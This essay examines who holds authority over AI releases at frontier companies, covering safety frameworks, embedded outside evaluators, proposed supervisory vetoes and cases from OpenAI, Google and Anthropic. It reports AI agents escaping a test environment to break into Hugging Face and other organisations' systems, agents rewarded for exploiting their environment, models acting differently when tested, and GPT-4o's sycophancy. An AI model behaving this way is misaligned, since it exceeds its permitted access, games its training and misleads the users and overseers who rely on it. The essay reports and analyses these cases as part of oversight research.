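Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework didn't mention the matter. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

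Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In governance, which includes decision-making, it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. So companies could have improved a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

| Developer | Governance overall | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Ability to challenge management | Board risk committee | Outside audit |
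|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |

Go/no-go rules were the strongest part of decision-making, with ten of the twelve companies scoring at least 50%. Companies evidently find it much easier to write down how management decides than to give someone the standing to disagree. Ten companies had no management risk committee or barely mentioned one. The exceptions were Meta, which scored 25%, and the Emirati company G42, which scored 90% for its board of risk, legal and responsible-AI executives. Even Anthropic's 75% for outside audit covered checks on whether the company had followed its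 procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company could score well with a long document it doesn't follow, or badly with a short one despite careful testing. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. Deciding whether a passage deserves 25% or 50% is also partly subjective, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. Google DeepMind's low governance score is therefore weak evidence that its executives ignore their researchers, but good evidence that outsiders can't tell from its framework who would have to listen to those researchers.

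### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the most capable AI to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* records that Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support, though Hassabis thought the details still needed work.

OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise:

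- Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, has a team of six for four months. It will look at whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR, which tests AI systems, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to study OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults.
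- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

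The restriction on conversations matters because some of the relevant knowledge is hard to convey in writing. An outsider who read the forty transcripts from the invented meeting but couldn't talk to the two testers would miss it. Von Arx made much the same point when she said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

OpenAI presents the November pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. But the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise of employee-level access, and the omission looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat from that promise.

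### What an outsider can do about a disagreement

Suppose Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests miss a serious form of deception, and OpenAI disagrees. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material. Transluce may tell readers if these cuts affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two sides disagree about access or cuts, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the uncut report.

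Apollo Research has similar terms. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

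None of this lets an evaluator hold a release. An alarming report could stop one only if the committee read it and used its own authority. That is still more than evaluators had when they tested a nearly finished model from outside, and it gives independent information to people who can act on it. It works only if the report arrives in time and the part-time committee has somebody to read it closely. Stelling and colleagues found no company whose 2025 framework promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, so even the right to describe a cut is progress.

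*Who Can Say No?* asks for much more, using bank supervisors as its model. A bank can't choose whether to pay its supervisor, who can start with questions, move on to warnings and orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team inside the company, paid from a fund that all the developers pay into. A team member who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability level, and the use of agents outside a closed environment.

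By that standard, an auditor paid by the company starts at a disadvantage. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron, approved its accounts, and collapsed along with it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes part of the problem, but it still depends on OpenAI for computing power, office space, and approval of the staff it sends.

### Would outsiders know enough?

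Visiting evaluators usually know less about a model than the people who trained it. If decisions should move towards the people who understand the model, that seems to count against giving outsiders a say. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) attributes much of this gap in knowledge to late and narrow access. It argues that testing a finished model shortly before release can't reveal dangers that arise while the company uses the model internally. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's own monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Evaluators inside the company can follow a model as it develops.

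An outsider with a veto also needs to know less than a person who designs the product. To delay Monday's launch, an evaluator only needs to see that forty transcripts raise a serious question and that nobody has run the test that would answer it. The company would still choose between limiting conversation length and doing another round of training, which takes far more knowledge.

It is less clear what standard an auditor should check against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and found that developers' emerging practices often fit badly with established risk management. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer.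 This gives evaluators something definite to test, though a developer could make only claims that it expects to pass. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

### Captured vetoes and impatient rivals

The company would have a reason to win over outsiders with real power. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a supervisor would depend on the developer for access, and that people qualified to supervise have often worked for a developer or soon will. They propose a waiting period before supervisors can take a job with a developer, and a public record of every limit on access. They expect these rules to reduce the dependence and make it easier to see, but not end it. To test a supervisor's independence, they suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the pension.

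A supervisor may also hold a power and never use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the most severe one when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Or a supervisor may use the power too much, just as a tester who is punished only for accidents has reason to be too cautious. The remedies Rosenbacke and colleagues propose include a fixed standard of evidence, a fast appeal, a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body could extend, and a requirement that the supervisor also record decisions not to act. They accept that no rule removes the judgement needed to set the standard of evidence, since supervisors will interrupt safe work if it is too low and let danger through if it is too high.

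A harder objection is that if one developer accepts a veto over its releases and the others don't, it may lose customers to a rival whose model is no safer. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, releasing its own would add only a little risk. Stelling and colleagues warned that clauses like this could let the whole industry lower its standards. Inside a company, they also mean that a tester who shows that a model is dangerous can still lose the argument to someone who shows that a competitor's model is dangerous too.

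*Who Can Say No?* proposes to get around this by starting with steps that one company can take alone. A developer would publish who can stop what, how long it took to build each model, and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also publish in advance the checks it must finish before the next major step. None of this would give rivals technical secrets or force the developer to slow down. Binding vetoes would come later, by contract, and take effect only once an agreed number of companies had signed, as many treaties do.

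A contract can't bind a company that would rather withdraw from it than delay a model that took years of work, so the paper predicts that lasting oversight will need legislation. Until then, a developer that exceeds its own published limit would have to explain itself publicly but could still release the model.

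## Whether technical staff at AI companies know best

The four views disagree partly about a factual question, which is who knows what. Giving technical staff the decision makes sense only if they know much more about a model than management does. They can have the real say without formal authority only if executives know too little to choose for themselves. The case for letting management decide assumes that technical staff have only part of the knowledge a decision needs. A power to stop is useful only if whoever holds it can recognise a danger.

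### Why a model is hard to judge from a distance

Nobody can calculate what a language model will do before it is trained, the way an engineer can calculate what a bridge will carry before it is built. Training sets billions of numbers that no person wrote, so developers have to test the model to find out what it does.

Even small experiments are hard to predict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The best models closed only about half the gap between the error from assuming the score would not change and the smallest error that random variation in training allows. The study tested AI models rather than people, but human researchers face the same randomness.

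The people who run the tests therefore learn things first. Much of what they learn is specific knowledge, which is hard to pass on, and it goes out of date quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. An executive who formed an opinion of Claude in February and then spent six months on other work would have been badly out of date.

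Outsiders can't easily check what the staff believe, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Pistillo and colleagues, from Apollo Research, complain that companies disclose how they use these models voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company chooses its own measures. Unlike a chemist repeating a rival's experiment, a university computer scientist can't test a model that OpenAI hasn't released. This secrecy makes staff the best-informed people available, but they can still be wrong. Their shared mistakes may even last longer because nobody outside can test what they believe.

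### What the builders don't know

Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave, including one called "Hacker-Opus".

Developers can also miss things in their own records. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's staff had built the models and kept the transcripts, but they did not look for such cases until a competitor's accident prompted them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta made a similar disclosure.

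A company's knowledge of its model is spread across different teams. The researchers who set the rewards know what training was meant to encourage, and the testers know how the model behaves in conversation. Security engineers see which computers it contacts, and sales staff hear what customers do with it. A security engineer who notices odd traffic may not know what the model was supposed to be doing, so a policy of letting experts decide would still need to specify which experts.

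These people may not know how a model affects patients or pupils. The two testers in the invented launch meeting can show that the chatbot agrees to a larger dose of heart medicine, but they probably can't say which patients would take it or how often a pharmacist would catch the mistake. A hospital pharmacist could make a good guess at both without knowing anything about how models are trained.

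AI developers haven't always welcomed the knowledge of experts in other fields. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) drew on 68 interviews with developers who built AI for places with few resources. It found that the developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists mainly as data collectors, and blamed poor data on these experts being corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and frontier developers may behave differently.

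### Developers at a fashion company

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) follows AI developers who needed other employees' knowledge but couldn't order them to share it. The three Stanford researchers studied a large New York fashion company, which they call Weave, from October 2019 to December 2023. One of them joined its AI team as an observer, attended its weekly meetings, read its internal messages and went on shop visits. The team grew from ten developers to more than fifty. It had the backing of the chief operating officer, to whom it reported directly, but no authority over the staff whose work it was trying to improve.

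The researchers compared two projects by the same developers. The first, which began in May 2020, was to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among some 180 shops. Ten employees called allocators made these decisions. They all reported to one manager, who told them to make time for the developers. Allocation was the core of their job, so they cared what kind of tool they got, and they all described the work similarly. They often overrode the company's sales forecasts. When a developer asked one allocator how he decided to override them, he said it was hard to explain: "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while." The developers couldn't turn that feeling into software, but they could see that the forecasts were bad. They built a better forecasting tool, and the allocators quickly adopted it.

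The second project began in July 2021 and aimed to help shops schedule their staff so that they sold more per dollar of wages. Finance managers suspected that some shop managers were bad at scheduling. The developers chose nine shop managers to ask about this, but had to go through regional and district managers to reach each one, and spoke to five. Those five had other work to do, such as changing shop windows, and had little interest in scheduling software.

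The visits suggested a different explanation. Shop managers were giving their most experienced salespeople full hours because they thought cutting those hours would damage morale. One admitted to typing random sales figures into the company's planning spreadsheet and adjusting them until it showed the required payroll percentage. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. District managers wanted schedules to follow the number of visitors, while finance managers wanted a lower ratio of payroll to sales. Under pressure to deliver something, the developers chose the finance managers' measure more or less arbitrarily. The resulting tool had no discernible effect on the shop managers' performance, and Weave's executives halted the work and decided to buy another company's software.

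The developers had already used the same methods successfully, so inexperience can't explain the failure. But Narayanan and colleagues picked the two projects for their contrast, and the projects differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. Weave is also a user of AI rather than a frontier developer.

The contrast is still useful for thinking about releases. Testers at an AI company can ask hospital pharmacists, who are rather like the allocators, whether a chatbot's advice on doses is dangerous. If they ask whether the chatbot is good for schools, they will hear different things from teachers, parents and pupils, much as the developers did about scheduling. Management, unlike the developers, could have ordered Weave's shop managers to cooperate, but an order wouldn't have made three groups agree on what a good schedule was.

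### The warning signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal team had already noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

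Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

This could have been a failure of knowledge, of authority or of reporting. A brief published on 21 September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, supports the first explanation. *Who Can Say No?* reports the panel's finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's approach to Hugging Face fits this, although the employees who made contact may not have been those who saw the traffic. The researchers responsible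 for training may also have missed something, since OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* describes the same weeks as a failure of reporting, saying teams "failed to raise alarms" about what they had observed. The two explanations are compatible, since people seldom raise an alarm about something they think is minor, and they may keep thinking it is minor if nobody tells them what another team saw.

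A lack of authority is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. It would mean somebody wanted to stop the test and couldn't, but the staff on call in June seem to have had the choice and decided to carry on. A stronger right to stop it wouldn't have changed that decision.

It would help to know whether those staff had heard about the discovery in May. If they hadn't, two parts of OpenAI each had information that could have added up to a warning, but nobody combined it. Its experts misjudged the danger despite knowing the main facts if they had. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

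The outside investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research can't answer that question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises its findings, which mostly concern 7 to 13 July, after both warnings. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. They set out to understand how the agents had behaved rather than what employees had known.

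### Whether insiders see further ahead

Technical staff might also know best where AI is heading, which matters more for decisions about the pace of research than for decisions about a single release. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

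PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the two groups, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, broadly agreed about what AI could already do. They differed about what would come next, which Sacher and colleagues attribute to different experiences of AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that AI cuts the time they need for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

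The staff's experience is evidence, because they work in a company that has reorganised itself around AI, but it is unrepresentative. Many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and staff with shares in the company have a reason to hope it will. The survey also covered staff in general, so its results don't isolate the views of the people who train and test models.

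Nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet, and there seems to be no good evidence that insiders forecast better. Their forecasts are also hard to compare with those of outside experts. In *Introducing LEAP*, which describes a panel of experts who make regular forecasts about AI, the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But in that scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. That is a much higher bar than one great discovery, so someone could be confident of the discovery and still doubt the rest.

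A fairer test would be to have staff and outsiders write down what they expect models to be able to do in six months, then compare the predictions with the results. Staff ought to be more accurate, since they have already used some of the models that will be out by then. That advantage wouldn't necessarily extend to forecasts for 2030, or to questions about unemployment, where an economist might do better.

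### When AI chooses the experiments

AI models are acquiring some of the researchers' expertise. *TasteVal* tests whether models can decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model or human expert being tested proposed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the programming so that coding skill wouldn't affect the outcome. They tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts, who had to work without AI advice. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip.

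Jaffe and Sherburn measured skill by the computing time it saves. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, which they left out of its average. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a person.

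The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, an eightfold rise in nine months. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the final results without regard to computing time, they found that the models' performance had doubled only every 14.6 months, about a 1.5-fold rise in nine months. The models' speed at reaching a good answer is improving much faster than the quality of their best answers.

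Each task also gave quick and reliable scores, which most research does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The vice-president in the launch meeting needs testers with the same skill, because they have to judge whether forty bad transcripts show a pattern or happened by chance.

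*TasteVal* doesn't test whether models can pick a problem worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The test measures agreement with the researchers rather than whether projects succeed, so a model would score lower if it spotted good projects they had overlooked.

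### Approving what nobody has read

Pistillo and colleagues divide the "handoff" of AI research to AI agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handoff of the work itself has gone furthest. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of agent effort for each working day of human effort.

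People don't have time to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that this would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Managers there now look for judgement and autonomy in new staff more than for technical expertise, which may also affect how much bargaining power technical staff have. Agents also spend a lot of time idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

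Other AI systems therefore do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. That means people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Such a small share needn't be alarming, since banks don't inspect every payment by hand either. The greater worry is that AI systems flag, filter and summarise the transcripts before a person sees any, so people won't see kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors don't detect.

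Decision-making has shifted to AI less than other work has. People still set the general direction of research, and executives and safety committees still decide whether to release a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says in its summary that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and deployment decisions too, but the evidence in its main text is weaker. That evidence is largely the 26% of work that Claude "leads" and an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment while people chose only the direction. Neither involves a decision to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues also argue for more outside monitoring of AI companies, which is Apollo Research's line of work.

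Their account of the pressure to go further is more convincing. Suppose human approvals take up 10% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Approvals then take up more than half of the project's time (0.1 out of 0.19), which makes them the obvious thing to cut. The companies expect agents to start developing their successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

A company's staff could keep formal authority over every decision while an AI agent gained real authority over some of them. Suppose that next year the vice-president asks the testers whether a new chatbot answers questions about medicines safely. The testers ask an agent that has just held 10,000 long conversations with the chatbot, and it recommends release. They can refuse, but they approve the release because they can't read the conversations by Monday.

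In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense to approve advice without reading it only if the adviser's aims are close enough to one's own. A vice-president who has worked with the testers for years can make a fair guess at their aims. If standard tests can't tell an ordinary model from one that researchers trained to misbehave, the testers have much less evidence about an AI agent's aims.

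## What happened when experts and management disagreed about a release

An expert has influenced a release if the company would have decided differently without the expert's view, so the cases to look for are those where experts and management disagreed at first and one side changed its position.

The disputes that become public are a biased sample. Staff who get their way have little reason to call a journalist, and from outside, a delayed feature looks like one that took longer to build. Suppose staff object to twenty releases, and management overrules them on five and gives way on fifteen. If reporters hear about four of the five disputes that management won and one of the fifteen that staff won, management will appear to have won 80% of disputes when it won 25%. Companies bias the record the other way when they publicise their own restraint.

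### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to improve its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. Engineers had also added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an unusually detailed account of its mistake, OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

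The update did well on the fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though staff had been discussing that risk for some time. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

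OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

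By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other measurements couldn't detect.

The launch was a more reasonable bet than it looks in hindsight, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 23% chance of a serious fault, which is probably too low to justify abandoning it. But the old version still worked, so OpenAI could have waited a week to find out what was bothering the testers. With only five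 major updates to learn from, it could hardly have known how reliable their feelings were.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had tested the new version of ChatGPT and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. Four said that users given the new version in a trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

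Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, but they suggest different remedies. If the testers couldn't say what was wrong, they needed time to investigate. If they had already identified the fault and lost the argument, more time would have helped only if they had used it to measure the fault. Such a measurement was possible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

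### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let qualitative signals about a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, block a launch even when the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, let some users try updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

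The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late March update that the company had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. The public also didn't know who had approved the April launch.

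OpenAI made more progress in August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, the same weakness that worries the two testers in the invented launch meeting. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

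Then in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees said Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI seems to have taken sycophancy more seriously, and GPT-5 improved as a result. Still, the company doesn't seem to have disclosed any launch that it held back solely because of a tester's impression, though the public usually wouldn't know about a launch that never happened. Its board's safety committee has formally requested two delays, but OpenAI hasn't said why.

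### Google's unreleased chatbots

Around 2021, researchers at Google wanted to release a chatbot, first called Meena and then LaMDA, but executives refused. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, had started the project on the side. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, joined later. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes the team asking for at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model. Google's leaders replied that the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager.

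De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives wouldn't approve a public demonstration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the pair to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots. Google replied that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day.

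Some of Google's ethics researchers had warned about models like LaMDA, but current and former employees said executives were also worried about the company's reputation and the search advertising that earned most of its money. Concern about advertising alone might have led Google to refuse, so the refusal doesn't show that the researchers persuaded executives.

An employee may have stopped a release without persuading management. Google considered launching a version of its chatbot LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the idea when his conclusion began causing controversy internally. Google said Lemoine's concerns had no merit, and dismissed him after he published conversations with LaMDA.

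Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, the month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. When staff tried out Bard, the chatbot Google was preparing, one found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's message asking the company not to launch Bard.

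In March, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled members of her own team who had written that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. If her account is right, the reviewers probably affected the terms of the launch, even though they couldn't prevent it.

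Over about two years, Google's management refused to let researchers launch a chatbot, then overruled reviewers who opposed launching one. Pressure from a competitor explains this reversal better than any change in how much management respected expertise. It may not be the whole explanation, because Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate in the meantime.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

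Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners looks more like a case where the company acted on technical evidence. The model had shown signs of unusual ability during training, and Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, its first such check. Staff gained access on 24 February.

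Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to find out how hackers could misuse its models, began testing Mythos between events at a wedding in Bali. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, an extract from a Bloomberg report, says he was staggered by what it could do. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two.

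Executives can act on a finding like that much more easily than on a feeling that a chatbot is slightly off, because they can see that 181 is far more than two without understanding how the attacks work. Anthropic concluded that the same skills would help attackers as well as defenders.

No written rule forced Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company stated that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Management could therefore have released the model more widely without breaking that policy, so whoever made the decision had to find the evidence persuasive. The company's report on the model says only that "we decided" and doesn't name anyone. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the company's strategy in October by saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. That makes Amodei publicly answerable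 for the decision, but it doesn't show who first argued for it.

No public evidence suggests that anyone senior wanted a general release. Management and the testers may simply have agreed once they saw the results, in which case the evidence mattered but they had no dispute to settle. Amodei's research background probably made agreement easier. The announcement also advertised how powerful the model was, so Anthropic gained something by holding it back.

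Outsiders can't easily judge whether the evidence justified the restriction. The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog compared what Anthropic had published to a "highlight reel", since the company hadn't disclosed how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code as vulnerable. The concern about misuse shaped the product as well as delaying it. In June, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without some of those safeguards.

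There may soon be a harder case. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, which is too few to establish how common that view is. But some staff have made their opinion known before the decision, so outsiders will at least be able to compare it with what management does.

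### Companions and erotic conversations

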